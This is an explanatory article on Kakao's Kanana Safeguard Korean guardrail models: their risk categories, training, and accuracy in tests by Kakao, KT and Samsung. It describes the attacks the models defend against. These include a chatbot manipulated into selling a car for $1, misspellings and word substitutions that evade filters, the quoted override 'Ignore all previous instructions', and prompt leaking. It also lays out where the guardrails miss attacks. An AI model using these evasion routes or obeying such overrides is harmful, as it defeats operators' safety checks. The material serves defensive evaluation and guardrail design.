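# Kanana Safeguard: Kakao's open Korean-language guardrail models

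## What is Kanana Safeguard, and how does it reach a verdict?

Kanana Safeguard is a family of three Korean-language guardrail models that the South Korean internet company Kakao released on 27 May 2025. A guardrail model is a classifier that checks what users send to a chatbot, or what the chatbot replies, and flags whatever a policy forbids. The harm model (kanana-safeguard-8b) detects harmful content such as hate speech or help with crimes. Siren (kanana-safeguard-siren-8b) detects user requests that carry legal or policy risk, such as requests for medical advice. The Prompt model (kanana-safeguard-prompt-2.1b) detects prompt attacks, which are messages written to make a chatbot ignore its instructions, break its rules or reveal hidden text. Kakao uses the name "Kanana Safeguard" for both the harm model and the whole family.

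### A filter on each side of the chatbot

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which responds to whatever text it receives, and a malicious user can exploit that. Kakao's *AI’s self-protection system*, a chapter on how the company built the Kanana Safeguard models, describes an American case in which a user's instructions led a car dealer's chatbot to approve the sale of a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. The user did not get the car, but the service went offline for a while.

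An operator can write stricter instructions for the chatbot. It can also train the underlying model toward acceptable answers, although a company using somebody else's model usually cannot. The third option is to filter the text that goes in and comes out. The simplest filters match forbidden words, but users quickly get around them, for example by typing 폭1탄 instead of 폭탄 ("bomb"). A language model can still recognise the altered word, which is why Kakao chose language models as its filters.

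The filter should check both the user's message and the chatbot's reply. Suppose a user asks for bomb-making instructions and tells the chatbot to write "apple" wherever it means "bomb". A filter that checks only the reply may let it through because the text appears to be about apples, whereas the user's message contains the original request. An innocent-looking question can also draw a harmful answer, and in that case only checking the reply helps.

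Each message requires three model runs: two checks and one answer. Kakao argues that if a large commercial model handled all three, costs would rise with every new customer and slow answers would drive customers away. Guardrail models are therefore usually small. *SafePro* (2026), a paper on the safety of AI agents, describes them as small specialised models that developers fine-tune to detect unsafe prompts and responses. The word "guardrail" can also be used more broadly. LY Corporation's engineering blog post *안전은 기본, 비용 절감은 덤* applies it to every device that keeps an AI service on course, like the barrier at the edge of a road.

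A guardrail model only returns a label. The operator's software has to act on that label by blocking the message, warning the user or keeping a record.

### The release

Kakao (2025) announced the three models in a press release and put them on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute them, including commercially. Kakao built them by further training Kanana, its own language model, on data that reflects Korean language and culture. Kakao said it did this because most open guardrails were developed in an English-language setting and missed Korean honorifics, metaphors and internet slang, as well as risks particular to Korean culture.

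Kakao also presented itself as the first Korean company to release such models openly. An individual contributor, heegyu, had a Korean guardrail model, *KoSafeGuard-8b-0503*, on Hugging Face in 2024, but Kakao's claim covers only companies.

Kakao was still promoting the models more than a year later. In June 2026, the cloud provider kt cloud said it would connect Kanana Safeguard to RAG Suite 2.0, its chatbot platform for public-sector customers (김, *kt클라우드-카카오, 안전한 공공·금융 AI 만든다*, 2026). That August, Kakao presented the models to a council on AI user protection run by South Korea's broadcasting and communications regulator (박, *AI가 쏟아내는 불법·유해정보…가드레일로 막는다*, 2026).

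### Why three models and not one

| Model | Parameters | What it classifies | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm model | 8 billion | User messages and chatbot replies | SAFE, UNSAFE-S1 to UNSAFE-S7 |
| Siren | 8 billion | User messages | SAFE, UNSAFE-I1 to UNSAFE-I4 |
| Prompt model | 2.1 billion | User messages | SAFE, or a code that begins with UNSAFE-A |

Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. Models with more of them generally make better judgements but cost more to run. Each letter-and-digit code stands for one risk category, such as S4 for crime.

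One of Kakao's three reasons for the split is that the risks differ in kind. Detecting sexual content and detecting a prompt attack require different criteria, which Kakao expected a single model to blur. That is plausible, but the chapter includes no measurement of how much worse a combined model would perform.

Another reason is that some verdicts need more text than others. Kakao gives the example of a user who has hurt a hand and asks whether soju, the Korean spirit, can be used as a disinfectant. A wrong answer could injure the user, so Kakao wants the service to be able to warn the user as soon as the question arrives, whatever the chatbot would have replied. Siren flags the message as a request for expert advice. If a user suggests secretly photographing an exam paper, however, whether the exchange is harmful depends on the chatbot's reply, so the classifier needs both the message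 and the reply, which only the harm model accepts.

The remaining reason is cost. Large models are slow and expensive to run, while small ones raise more false alarms, so Kakao used 8 billion parameters for judgements it considered complex and 2.1 billion for those it considered simpler. Cost explains why the Prompt model is small better than it explains why the harm model and Siren are separate, since those two are the same size. Full coverage requires running all three models on each user message and the harm model again on the reply. That makes four runs per exchange, so the cost of each run matters a good deal.

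### One conversation through the harm model

In Kakao's own example, a user asks to be taught how to steal a friend's belongings in secret. The operator's software puts this request into a fixed template before passing it to the harm model. TensorBlock's *kakaocorp/kanana-safeguard-8b*, a compressed repackaging of the model, reproduces the template. It opens with a system line that describes the task as classifying a conversation between a human and an AI, and includes the instruction "Respond only with the taxonomy code". The taxonomy is the fixed list of risk categories that a guardrail model can report. The system line also lists the eight permitted answers, which are SAFE and seven UNSAFE codes. Below it are two slots, one for the human's words and one for the AI's. At this point the request fills the human slot and the AI slot is empty. The template ends with the marker that opens the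 assistant's turn, and the model has to continue from there.

The harm model is a language model. It computes a probability for every token, or unit of text, in its vocabulary, and the software takes the most probable one as the next piece of output. Kakao trained the model to concentrate the probability on the eight codes. For the theft request, the likely output is UNSAFE-S4, and an operator can end the exchange at this stage by blocking the request.

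Suppose instead that the operator lets the request through, or checks only replies. The chatbot answers, the software puts the answer into the AI slot beside the original request, and the harm model runs on the pair. Kakao describes how the verdict then varies with the answer:

- If the chatbot advises slipping the item into a bag while the friend is away, the verdict is unsafe.
- If the chatbot declines to help, the verdict is SAFE.
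- If the chatbot explains that stealing is illegal and a breach of trust, the verdict is again SAFE.

So the same request can get an UNSAFE code when checked alone and a SAFE verdict when checked together with a refusal. In the second run, the request is context and the verdict depends on how the chatbot handled it. An operator has to choose which run to act on. Blocking at the request is more cautious, but it also stops conversations in which the chatbot would have refused politely or talked the user out of the idea.

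Siren and the Prompt model stop after the first run. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail software runs many guardrails through one interface and lets a developer pass a chatbot reply along with the user's message. According to the documentation page *Kanana Safeguard*, only the harm model uses the reply.

### What the single token saves, and what it costs

Kanana Safeguard reaches a verdict in a single generation step because its whole answer is one token, such as UNSAFE-S4. A language model would normally split such a code into three to six tokens, by Kakao's count, and generate them one at a time, running the network again for each. Kakao avoided this by making each complete code a single token during training.

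Kakao lists faster inference, lower resource use and more consistent output as the gains, and notes that a live service may receive hundreds or thousands of requests at once. The saving applies only to writing the answer. The model still has to process the whole template and conversation first, which is most of the work when the chatbot's reply is long. The saving is still large compared with a guardrail that writes a paragraph of reasoning before its verdict.

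Kanana Safeguard can report only one category per message because its verdict is a single token. A message that is both hateful and sexual gets one code, so an operator who counts incidents by category will undercount. Meta's Llama Guard guardrail models can report more than one category. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard*, they write "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories.

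Kakao's models also give no confidence score in normal use. The score field in any-guardrail is empty for them because, as *Kanana Safeguard* explains, the verdict carries no probability. DuoGuard, another open classifier, gives a separate probability for each of 12 categories, according to its documentation page, *DuoGuard*. An operator can use these to block everything above 0.9, for example, and send anything from 0.5 to 0.9 to a human reviewer. Kakao's verdict doesn't distinguish a borderline joke from an explicit threat if both get the same code. The models do compute probabilities to choose the verdict token, and anyone can download the weights, but a developer who wants to use the probabilities has to write code to extract them and then find out how reliable they are.

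Nor does the verdict come with reasons. A user who complains about a blocked message can learn the category and no more.

### What SAFE means

Kakao acknowledges that a SAFE verdict means only that the model found none of its own categories in the text. A user who asks for a stranger's home address may well get SAFE from the harm model, because personal information belongs to Siren's taxonomy. A risk that appears in none of the three taxonomies can pass all three models. In *Introducing any-guardrail*, Mozilla.ai lists this kind of mismatch among the reasons companies complain that guardrails do not work in their particular service.

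Results from other guardrails suggest the gap can be wide. *SafePro* tested two on unsafe instructions to AI agents that do professional work. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, which has fixed categories like Kakao's models, reached a detection accuracy of 10.9%, while gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, which applies a policy written by the operator, reached 50.5%. The second model is also larger and reasons before it answers, so the fixed list doesn't explain all of the difference.

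Kakao's models keep no conversation history. Two summaries of the harm model on the hosting site Featherless, *OpenLLM-Korea/kanana-safeguard-8b* (2025) and *Kanana Safeguard 8B*, list this as a limitation, and *Kanana Safeguard-Siren* does the same for Siren. A user might ask when a neighbour is likely to be at work and, a few messages later, how to open a door without its key. The second question alone could come from anyone who is locked out, and a guardrail that judges each message separately can't connect it to the first.

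Extra text in the slots can also skew the verdict. Platforms such as kt cloud's use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and gives them to the chatbot with the question. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested guardrails, including Meta's Llama Guard 4, with such documents in the input and found that harmless Wikipedia articles pushed verdicts toward "safe". The guardrails raised fewer false alarms on safe questions but were more likely to miss unsafe ones. Kakao's models may shift in the same way, which is worth testing before anyone gives them retrieved text.

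Kim Kyung-hoon, who leads AI safety at Kakao, told a developer conference in October 2026 that checking utterances is enough for conversational AI, but that a software agent must be checked at each step to see whether it has exceeded the authority its user gave it. Kakao intends to build such checks, according to 박 (2026), in *AI 에이전트 위험 사전에 잡는다…카카오, 세이프티 장치 마련 속도*.

### How to read a guardrail's scores

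Four figures are common in tests of guardrail models, and an invented example can define them. In this example, users send a chatbot 100 messages, 20 unsafe and 80 safe. A guardrail flags 16 of the unsafe messages and, wrongly, 8 of the safe ones, for a total of 24.

- Precision is the share of flagged messages that are truly unsafe: 16 / 24 = 0.67.
- Recall is the share of unsafe messages that the guardrail flags: 16 / 20 = 0.80.
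- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here gives 0.73. It runs from 0 to 1, and a low value of either component drags it down.
- The false positive rate is the share of safe messages that the guardrail wrongly flags: 8 / 80 = 0.10.

Two guardrails can have similar F1 scores but make different errors. Suppose a second guardrail flags only 14 of the same messages, 12 unsafe and 2 safe. Its precision is 0.86, its recall 0.60 and its F1 0.71, almost the same as before. But it raises 2 false alarms instead of 8 and misses 8 unsafe messages instead of 4. Developers of a children's service would choose the first guardrail because it misses fewer unsafe messages, while developers of a tool for crime novelists would choose the second to avoid false alarms.

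Precision, and therefore F1, also depends on the share of unsafe messages in the test set. In ToxicChat, a test set of real user messages to a public chatbot, roughly 7% are toxic, according to the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. If the first guardrail checked 1,000 messages, 7% of them unsafe, with the same recall and false positive rate, it would flag 56 of the 70 unsafe messages and 93 of the 930 safe ones. Most of its flags would then be false alarms, and its precision would drop from 0.67 to 0.38.

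Kakao tuned the Prompt model for high precision at launch and planned to raise recall in later updates. The model blocks messages before the chatbot can answer, and Kakao judged it worse to stop an ordinary user than to let an attack through. Kakao says this was acceptable because the harm model checks the reply afterwards. That check works when an attack ends in a harmful answer. It is much weaker against prompt leaking, an attack that tries to extract the chatbot's hidden instructions, because a reply that recites those instructions need not contain anything from the harm model's seven categories.

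## What does each model flag, and how was it trained?

According to *Kanana Safeguard 8B* and *Kanana Safeguard-Siren*, Kakao adapted its risk categories for Korea from guidelines by MLCommons, a non-profit association that develops AI benchmarks. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) gives the association's full definitions. The AILuminate benchmark grades chatbots by how often they give hazardous replies to 12,000 test prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards.

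The table lists Kakao's codes next to the closest AILuminate hazards. The matches in the last column are based on names and definitions, so some are approximate.

| Code | Category | Example or description | Closest AILuminate hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Hate | – | Hate |
| S2 | Bullying | – | None, though threats and intimidation count as nonviolent crimes |
| S3 | Sexual content | – | Sexual content |
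| S4 | Crime | A request for help with secretly stealing a friend's belongings | Violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, probably sex-related crimes and indiscriminate weapons |
| S5 | Child sexual exploitation | – | Child sexual exploitation |
| S6 | Suicide and self-harm | – | Suicide and self-harm |
| S7 | Misinformation | – | None |
| I1 | Adult-only matters | Requests about alcohol, tobacco, gambling or content for people aged 19 and over | None |
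| I2 | Professional advice | A question about disinfecting a hurt hand with soju | Specialised advice |
| I3 | Personal information | Requests for personal or sensitive data, or messages that contain it | Privacy |
| I4 | Intellectual property | Requests to use or copy copyrighted work without permission | Intellectual property |
| A-codes | Prompt attacks | An order to ignore the previous instructions, or to print the hidden ones | None |

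Kakao's chapter discusses two kinds of attack for the Prompt model: prompt injection, in which a user's message overrides the operator's instructions, and prompt leaking. It lists only one code for the model, A1, and does not match it to either kind.

MLCommons tests attacks in a separate benchmark, which covers the same 12 hazards and measures how much worse a chatbot does when the prompts are adversarial. An attack therefore matters there only if it elicits one of those hazards. The Prompt model flags the attempt itself, regardless of what the user wanted.

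### What Kakao merged, dropped and added

Seven of AILuminate's 12 hazards have a close counterpart in Kakao's list, four in the harm model and three in Siren. The categories Kakao merged are mostly about crime. AILuminate separates violent, nonviolent and sex-related crimes, while Kakao has only S4. However, the harm model might also report a question about sexual assault as S3.

Kakao's taxonomy has no separate code for weapons. AILuminate groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with high-yield explosives in one category, and counts the illegal manufacture of firearms as a nonviolent crime. Under Kakao's codes, all of these probably fall under S4. If so, a question about nerve gas would get the same code as one about shoplifting, and a service that wants to alert staff to the first but only decline the second would need another classifier.

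Defamation has no code either. Ghosh and colleagues define it as a statement that is verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation. If a user asks for an invented story about a named coworker taking bribes, the harm model could plausibly label the request as bullying, crime or misinformation. It could also return SAFE, since none of those category names clearly covers the case.

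The bullying category, S2, includes text that the original AILuminate list misses. AILuminate's hate category covers only text that demeans people for sensitive personal characteristics, and it expressly permits demeaning somebody for their profession or political affiliation. AILuminate classifies threats and psychological abuse as nonviolent crimes. A string of messages mocking a classmate's clothes would fit S2 but neither of these AILuminate categories.

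The misinformation category, S7, departs further from AILuminate, which mostly does not assess whether claims are true. AILuminate's human annotators check whether medical or legal advice carries a disclaimer, but not whether the advice is correct. Flagging misinformation requires judging truth, and the harm model can do this only from what it learned in training because it cannot look anything up. S7 is therefore probably least reliable on recent events.

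I1 is the only category that Kakao ties to a particular Korean law, the Juvenile Protection Act, which restricts what minors may buy or see. The AILuminate benchmark applies the same policies in every country it covers, so it could hardly have included a category tied to one country's law. Ghosh and colleagues present AILuminate's definitions as an international minimum and expect some providers to be stricter.

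Kakao's codes do not match those of other guardrails. *Llama Guard* lists S1 as violent crimes in Meta's models, while Kakao's harm model uses S1 for hate speech. A developer who switched from Llama Guard to Kakao's model but kept the old labels would record hate speech as violent crime.

Category names also don't show exactly what each category covers. AILuminate accepts replies that describe a crime and rejects those that enable, encourage or endorse it. Kakao's theft example is consistent with this rule, since a reply that explains why stealing is wrong passes. But AILuminate also has a rule for fiction, which allows a bank robber in a story to encourage his accomplice. Kakao's chapter has no such rule, so developers of a writing tool would have to test how the harm model treats a villain's dialogue.

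### What moving three hazards to Siren changes

AILuminate's annotators rate only the chatbot's reply, using the user's prompt as context. Siren judges the user's request instead, so Kakao applied the privacy, intellectual property and professional advice categories to requests rather than replies.

The models can therefore miss personal information that a user didn't ask for. If a user asks an ordinary question about a local shopkeeper and the chatbot's reply includes the man's home address, Siren checks only the question, which is harmless. The harm model checks the reply but has no code for personal information. The same gap exists for copyrighted text that a chatbot reproduces unasked. An operator worried about such replies needs another check on them.

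The move makes more sense for advice. The user who asks about soju means no harm, and Siren flags the question only because the answer could be wrong. AILuminate's rules allow a chatbot to answer a medical question if the reply includes a disclaimer, such as a suggestion to consult a professional. Siren doesn't receive the reply, so it can't apply that rule, and its flag is best treated as a notice that the answer needs care.

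Kakao suggests a warning here. A service could also attach a disclaimer to the chatbot's reply, give the chatbot stricter instructions for medical questions, or pass the user to a pharmacist. Blocking would be a poor response, since the user still has a hurt hand and will look for an answer somewhere else.

A service could handle other Siren codes differently. The documentation page *Kanana Safeguard* calls I1 "Adult Authentication" in English, which suggests an age check, with answers given only to users who have proved their age. I3 applies to messages that merely contain personal data, so a service could mask a phone number in a message before the chatbot receives it.

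Kakao's *Operation Policy*, the company's rules for its own services, forbids content that promotes alcohol or tobacco or depicts their excessive use, but allows scenes of ordinary adult drinking and smoking. I1 is a single code for the whole subject, so an operator that wants to keep this distinction has to make it by other means.

AILuminate and Siren also differ slightly in what counts as advice. Both categories cover finance, medicine and law, but AILuminate's also includes elections and Siren's also includes tax. Siren's list therefore omits questions about when and where to vote, and a chatbot can do real damage by answering those wrongly.

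### Labelled examples, noise and safe replies

Kakao built most of the training data itself. Professional labellers produced the core of it. Kakao then altered these examples, for instance by inserting noise, and added some public data for variety. For the harm model, Kakao also used synthetic (program-generated) Korean text, according to *Kanana Safeguard 8B*.

A labelled example pairs a message, or a message and a reply, with the correct verdict. The model processes the text, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct verdict token more probable. Over many examples, the model learns whatever features of the text go with each verdict.

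Noise prepares the model for typing mistakes and deliberate misspellings. Kakao doesn't specify what it inserted, but a stray digit, as in 폭1탄, would be an obvious choice. Corrupting a sentence but keeping its label creates a second training example and teaches the model that the corruption doesn't change the correct label. Noise may also help with synthetic text, which tends to be tidier than what people type in chats.

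The harm model's training data also included harmful questions with safe replies, labelled SAFE, to reduce false alarms. If every training conversation that began with a question about theft carried an UNSAFE label, the model could learn to react to the question and ignore the reply. It would then flag a chatbot for refusing to help. A refusal may even repeat the dangerous words, as in a reply that declines to explain how to steal. To label these examples correctly, the model has to take the reply into account.

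This remedy needs a reply to read, so it can't reduce false alarms on a user's message alone, such as a novelist's question about poisons. Reducing those takes examples of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In its chapter, Kakao does not mention any such examples for the harm model, and it gives no figures for the amount of data or the share that people labelled by hand.

### Why Kakao could not simply translate attack data

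Data was a harder problem for the Prompt model, and Kakao spent over 90% of that model's development time on it. The team wanted to build a small model quickly, but small models need more good data than large ones to perform as well. Kakao had no Korean attack data for training or testing, and the public datasets licensed for commercial use were in English, Chinese and other foreign languages.

Kakao first tried to translate the data with a language model, but the texts were attacks on language models, and the model could not translate them normally. If the model follows a sentence such as "Ignore all previous instructions," it also drops the instruction to translate.

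So Kakao turned to conventional machine translation, which translates a sentence into Korean without following it as an instruction. But this damaged some of the text. Many attacks depend on subtle or abstract wording that a capable language model will pick up, and a slight shift in nuance can make a sentence harmless even though it is still labeled as an attack. Training on such sentences would teach the Prompt model to flag harmless Korean.

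Kakao had a language model classify the translated prompts, because checking every translation by hand would have taken too long and cost too much. When the model's classification didn't match the original label, the team either retranslated the prompt or deleted it. To make this check reliable, the team built a small test set and refined the model's instructions through repeated experiments.

The check was practical, but it probably affected what the Prompt model learned, because Kakao kept a translated attack only if the classifying model still recognised it as one. Some of the deleted prompts may have been real attacks that were too subtle for that model, which would have left a larger share of obvious attacks in the data. Kakao does not report how many prompts it deleted or how often the classifier was wrong, so the size of this effect is unknown.

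Translation also couldn't supply attacks that the foreign datasets lacked, mainly prompt leaking. A typical prompt-leaking attempt tells the chatbot to output the text that defines its role and policy. Kakao had specialists in prompt attacks write some examples by hand and generated others by giving a language model carefully designed instructions. After refining and expanding this material, the team had about as many leaking examples as it had of other types.

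Kakao wanted the Prompt model to handle English as well, because most prompt attacks in circulation are in English and many Koreans know the language well enough to paste one into a Korean chatbot. A Korean-only filter would miss the attacks that are easiest to find.

The model also has to distinguish an attack from a mention of one. Kakao contrasts the order "Ignore the previous instructions" with a request to translate that sentence, which might be a disguised attack or a genuine request. Kakao's own team made genuine requests of this kind when it tried to translate its data. According to Kakao, newer language models are much less likely to mistake a quoted order for a real one, which makes it easier to let such requests through.

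### From a large prototype to 2.1 billion parameters

While data was scarce, Kakao built its prototypes on large language models. A large model has already learned a lot about language before it is trained to detect attacks, which partly makes up for the missing examples. As the data grew and improved, the team moved to smaller base models and adjusted the training settings by experiment.

The final model is less than one-twentieth the size of the first prototype. If Kakao measures size in parameters, the prototype had more than 42 billion, over five times as many as the harm model or Siren. A model that large would have needed too much compute to serve as a lightweight first check on every incoming message.

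Kakao acknowledges that small models often look impressive on benchmarks but disappoint in use, and that they have too little capacity to cover every situation in advance. Its approach was to release the model, monitor how it performed on the most common uses, and keep updating it. This suits a company that can monitor its own traffic, but an outside developer who downloads the weights has to do the monitoring and any retraining, or wait for Kakao's next version.

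### Why Kakao put precision first

Kakao expected a small model to make errors and had to decide which kind it preferred. Its chapter illustrates the choice with two cut-off lines. The stricter line favours precision, so the filter flags only malicious prompts but misses some of them. The looser line favours recall, so the filter catches every malicious prompt but also flags some normal ones.

Kakao launched with the stricter criterion for flagging attacks because a false alarm denies an innocent user the whole answer, while the harm model, which sees more of the conversation, still checks the reply to a missed attack. Kakao advises each company to balance false alarms against missed attacks to suit its own service, and a bank might well choose differently from a games publisher.

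This reasoning holds only if the operator also runs the reply check. Kakao released the models separately, and a developer who wants a filter that needs little compute may well use the 2.1-billion-parameter model without the 8-billion one. The smaller model is tuned to let doubtful messages through, and the replies to them would then go unchecked.

The harm model is likely to miss other attacks besides prompt leaking. An agreement to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1 is not hateful, sexual or an incitement to crime, and it does not obviously fit any of the harm model's other categories. If the Prompt model had missed that attack, the reply check would probably have let the answer through.

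## How accurate are the models in Kakao's tests and in other people's?

### Kakao's own scores

Kakao found no suitable Korean data for testing a guardrail, so it built its own test set. Kakao sorted the items into four levels of difficulty:

- Pass Required: core cases that follow directly from the policy and that a model must get right.
- Easy: clear and simple risks.
- Hard: ambiguous wording near the boundary, where the verdict depends on context.
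- Challenge: long or complicated sentences, or text with errors in it.

The harm model reached an F1 of 0.946 on Kakao's Korean data, according to the Featherless summary *Kanana Safeguard 8B*. It scored higher than Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o, though the summary doesn't give their scores. *Kanana Safeguard-Siren* reports an F1 of 0.926 for Siren, compared with 0.862 for GPT-4o, 0.692 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.652 for ShieldGemma. Kakao's chapter has no F1 for the Prompt model, but Kakao reports that all three models outperformed overseas guardrails on its test set and describes the Prompt model's English performance as comparable to that of foreign models.

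Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma had the two lowest scores on Siren's task, but those scores are weak evidence about how good the guardrails are. Both had an F1 of about 0.667, which a filter would get by flagging everything if half the test items were unsafe (a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5). ShieldGemma had little chance of doing well, because a request for medical advice or cigarettes fits none of its four harm types. GPT-4o is the more useful comparison, because an operator can describe any category in its instructions.

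Kakao's tests also favored its own models. Kakao wrote the policy, produced most of the training data and built the test, so its models had probably learned from examples much like the ones in the test. In the harm model's comparison, GPT-4o was given instructions but no examples ("zero-shot"). Kakao doesn't break the scores down by difficulty, so a model could score an F1 of 0.946 and still do poorly on the Challenge items if most of the set was easy. Nobody outside the company can check this, because the test set is private.

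### KT's tests of Korean replies

The most detailed outside test comes from KT, a South Korean telecoms company that has its own guardrail model. *Guard Vector* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares KT's model with Kakao's harm model and Llama Guard 3 on two sets of Korean chatbot replies. KT's *Responsible AI Technical Report* (2025) gives the same scores, so the two documents count as one test.

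KT's own set has 7,342 replies in 11 risk categories, and Kor Ethical QA, a public set, has 29,146 replies. In each set, half the replies are safe and half are unsafe. The questions all touch on harmful subjects, so a safe reply is typically a refusal or a responsible answer. KT reports F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test set | Guardrail | F1 | Unsafe replies missed | Safe replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
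| KT's own set | Harm model | 93.45 | 10.65% | 1.88% |
| KT's own set | Llama Guard 3 | 82.05 | 30.37% | 0.08% |
| KT's own set | KT's model | 98.38 | 2.40% | 0.82% |
| Kor Ethical QA | Harm model | 80.20 | 0.94% | 47.98% |
| Kor Ethical QA | Llama Guard 3 | 83.29 | 28.61% | 0.03% |
| Kor Ethical QA | KT's model | 97.75 | 3.96% | 0.46% |

The harm model made opposite kinds of errors on KT's test set and the public Kor Ethical QA set. On KT's set, it let through about one in ten unsafe replies and hardly ever flagged a safe one. On Kor Ethical QA, it caught almost all the unsafe replies but also flagged nearly half of the safe ones, about 7,000 of 14,573. Its F1 score was somewhat lower on Kor Ethical QA, but F1 alone doesn't show this difference in the type of error.

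A reader can work this out even from KT's summary results, which give only F1 and the balanced error rate (BER), the average of the miss rate and the false positive rate. Call recall r and the false positive rate f. The miss rate is then 1 − r, and on a set that is half safe and half unsafe:

F1 = 2r / (2r + (1 − r) + f) = 2r / (2r + 2 × BER)

Solving for r gives r = F1 × BER / (1 − F1). For Kor Ethical QA, with an F1 of 0.8020 and a BER of 0.2446, r is 0.991, so the harm model missed about 1% of unsafe replies. It wrongly flagged about 48% of safe ones, since f = 2 × 0.2446 − 0.009 = 0.48. For KT's own set, with a BER of 0.0627, the same steps give about 10.5% of unsafe replies missed and 2% of safe ones wrongly flagged. These results match the detailed error rates in the paper's appendix, which the table uses, to within rounding.

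### Why the two sets disagree

Bad labels in Kor Ethical QA are an unlikely explanation. KT had not trained its model on that set, yet the model separated the safe replies from the unsafe ones with few errors of either kind, so the difference must be recognisable from the replies themselves.

KT's test setup may have hurt the harm model's results. Lee and colleagues at KT had the guardrails classify replies, not user prompts, and they describe the reply as the classifier's only input, whereas Kakao trained the harm model to judge a reply alongside its question. KT also gave the harm model a minimal instruction but used Llama Guard 3's own default template. Either choice could have caused more false alarms. But KT treated both sets the same way, and the harm model flagged fewer than 2% of safe replies on KT's own set, so the setup alone can't explain the false alarms.

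The mix of subjects may matter more. Sexual content, racial discrimination and gender discrimination make up nearly half of Kor Ethical QA, while KT spread its own set fairly evenly over 11 categories. A classifier that reacts too strongly to any mention of sex or race would do much worse on Kor Ethical QA. KT doesn't report the harm model's errors by category, so this explanation is a guess.

The harm model flagged most of the unsafe replies in KT's set that fall outside its own categories. Of the 3,671 unsafe replies, 1,349 concern privacy, copyright, specialist advice or an AI that claims to have human qualities, and the model has no code for any of these. It missed 391 unsafe replies in all, so even if every miss was among those 1,349, it flagged at least 958 of them, or 71%. Presumably it reported them under codes such as crime or misinformation. The gaps in Kakao's taxonomy are therefore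 narrower in practice than the list of codes suggests. But KT's questions were written to draw out harmful replies, so the gaps may still be wide when a chatbot gives out somebody's home address in answer to an innocent question.

KT's labels could also account for some of the misses. KT grades replies from 0 to 3 for severity and counts everything above 0 as unsafe, so a mildly objectionable reply that Kakao's policy allows would count as a miss.

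### Harmless replies with alarming words

KT ran a separate test for over-blocking, which is when a guardrail flags so much harmless text that a service becomes less useful. The test uses 108 replies that are all safe but contain words that might set off a filter. Similar examples in KT's training data include advice on gutting a fish and on making a festival crowd "burn with excitement".

The harm model passed 82 of the 108, or 75.9%. Llama Guard 3 and KT's model each passed 107, or 99.1%, although KT had trained its model on 904 similar examples. With so few items, chance could move the harm model's result by about eight percentage points in either direction, which can't plausibly explain a gap of 23 points.

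Another Korean developer, MarkrAI, found the same weakness in user prompts. The model card for its competing guardrail, *ksafeguard-8b*, implies that the harm model flagged at least 31% of the safe prompts in an over-blocking benchmark.

The false positive rates of 24% and 48% apply to text that looks risky. KT didn't test the harm model on replies about everyday topics such as recipes, homework and travel, which make up most of what a general-purpose chatbot writes. Its false positive rate on those is probably much lower. A counselling service or a sex-education site would be closer to KT's conditions, and its operator can expect many harmless answers to be blocked unless they add a second check.

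### Checking a reply while the chatbot writes it

Many chatbots show a reply as they generate it. A guardrail that checks only the finished reply will flag harmful text after the user has read it, unless the operator holds the text back, which makes the service feel slow. KT therefore also ran a streaming test, in which the guardrail checked everything written so far after every 100 characters, and the first UNSAFE verdict ended the reply.

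This arrangement can only add flags. A safe reply of 400 characters has four chances to trigger a false alarm where before it had one, and an unsafe reply has four chances to be caught. KT repeated the test with checks every 50 characters. The harm model's results were:

| Test set | When the guardrail checks | F1 | Unsafe replies missed | Safe replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KT's own set | At the end | 93.45 | 10.65% | 1.88% |
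| KT's own set | Every 100 characters | 90.38 | 6.89% | 12.94% |
| KT's own set | Every 50 characters | 86.35 | 5.80% | 23.97% |
| Kor Ethical QA | At the end | 80.20 | 0.94% | 47.98% |
| Kor Ethical QA | Every 100 characters | 73.94 | 0.47% | 69.69% |
| Kor Ethical QA | Every 50 characters | 71.94 | 0.34% | 77.38% |

On the all-safe set, the share of replies that passed fell from 75.9% to 63.9% with checks every 100 characters. The result on KT's own set is more worrying, because the harm model had done so well there. Its false positive rate rose almost sevenfold, and it caught about a third of the unsafe replies it had missed before.

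Llama Guard 3's score on KT's set rose from 82.05 to 85.64 under the same conditions. It had missed nearly a third of the unsafe replies and raised almost no false alarms, so the extra chances mostly helped.

KT trained one version of its own model only on complete replies, and its score fell even further than the Kakao harm model's, from 98.84 to 83.61. A version trained on partial replies lost just 0.02. Half a sentence can look like the start of something harmful, and a classifier trained only on finished text has had no examples of this to learn from. Kakao's licence allows developers to retrain the harm model on partial replies, which would probably help.

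Without retraining, an operator has to choose between checking replies more often, which raises more false alarms, and checking less often, which lets the user read more of an unsafe reply before it is cut off. With checks every 100 characters, when the harm model caught an unsafe reply, it did so on average 45% of the way through in KT's set and 51% in Kor Ethical QA.

### Harmful content in Samsung's and mozilla.ai's tests

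Samsung SDS, an IT services company in the Samsung group, also compared its own guardrail with Kakao's. *SGuard-v1* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 of 0.896 for Kakao's harm model on a private Korean dataset, compared with 0.900 for Samsung's content filter and 0.827 for Llama Guard 4. Because Samsung tested its own product on its own data, its lead of 0.004 is effectively a tie. The result is also the best outside support for Kakao's claim that its models beat foreign guardrails in Korean. However, Samsung gives no precision or recall for this test, so Kakao's model could still have either of the error patterns that KT found.

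In English the harm model held up better than one might expect of a model that Kakao trained primarily for Korean. Samsung ran it on five public sets:

- HarmfulQA: 0.89
- BeaverTails: 0.83
- XSTest: 0.74
- OpenAI Moderation: 0.73
- ToxicChat: 0.62

Kakao's model averages 0.76, compared with 0.83 for Samsung's filter, 0.79 for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B and 0.62 for Llama Guard 4. ToxicChat is the hardest of the five for Kakao's model, perhaps partly because its small share of toxic messages lowers precision.

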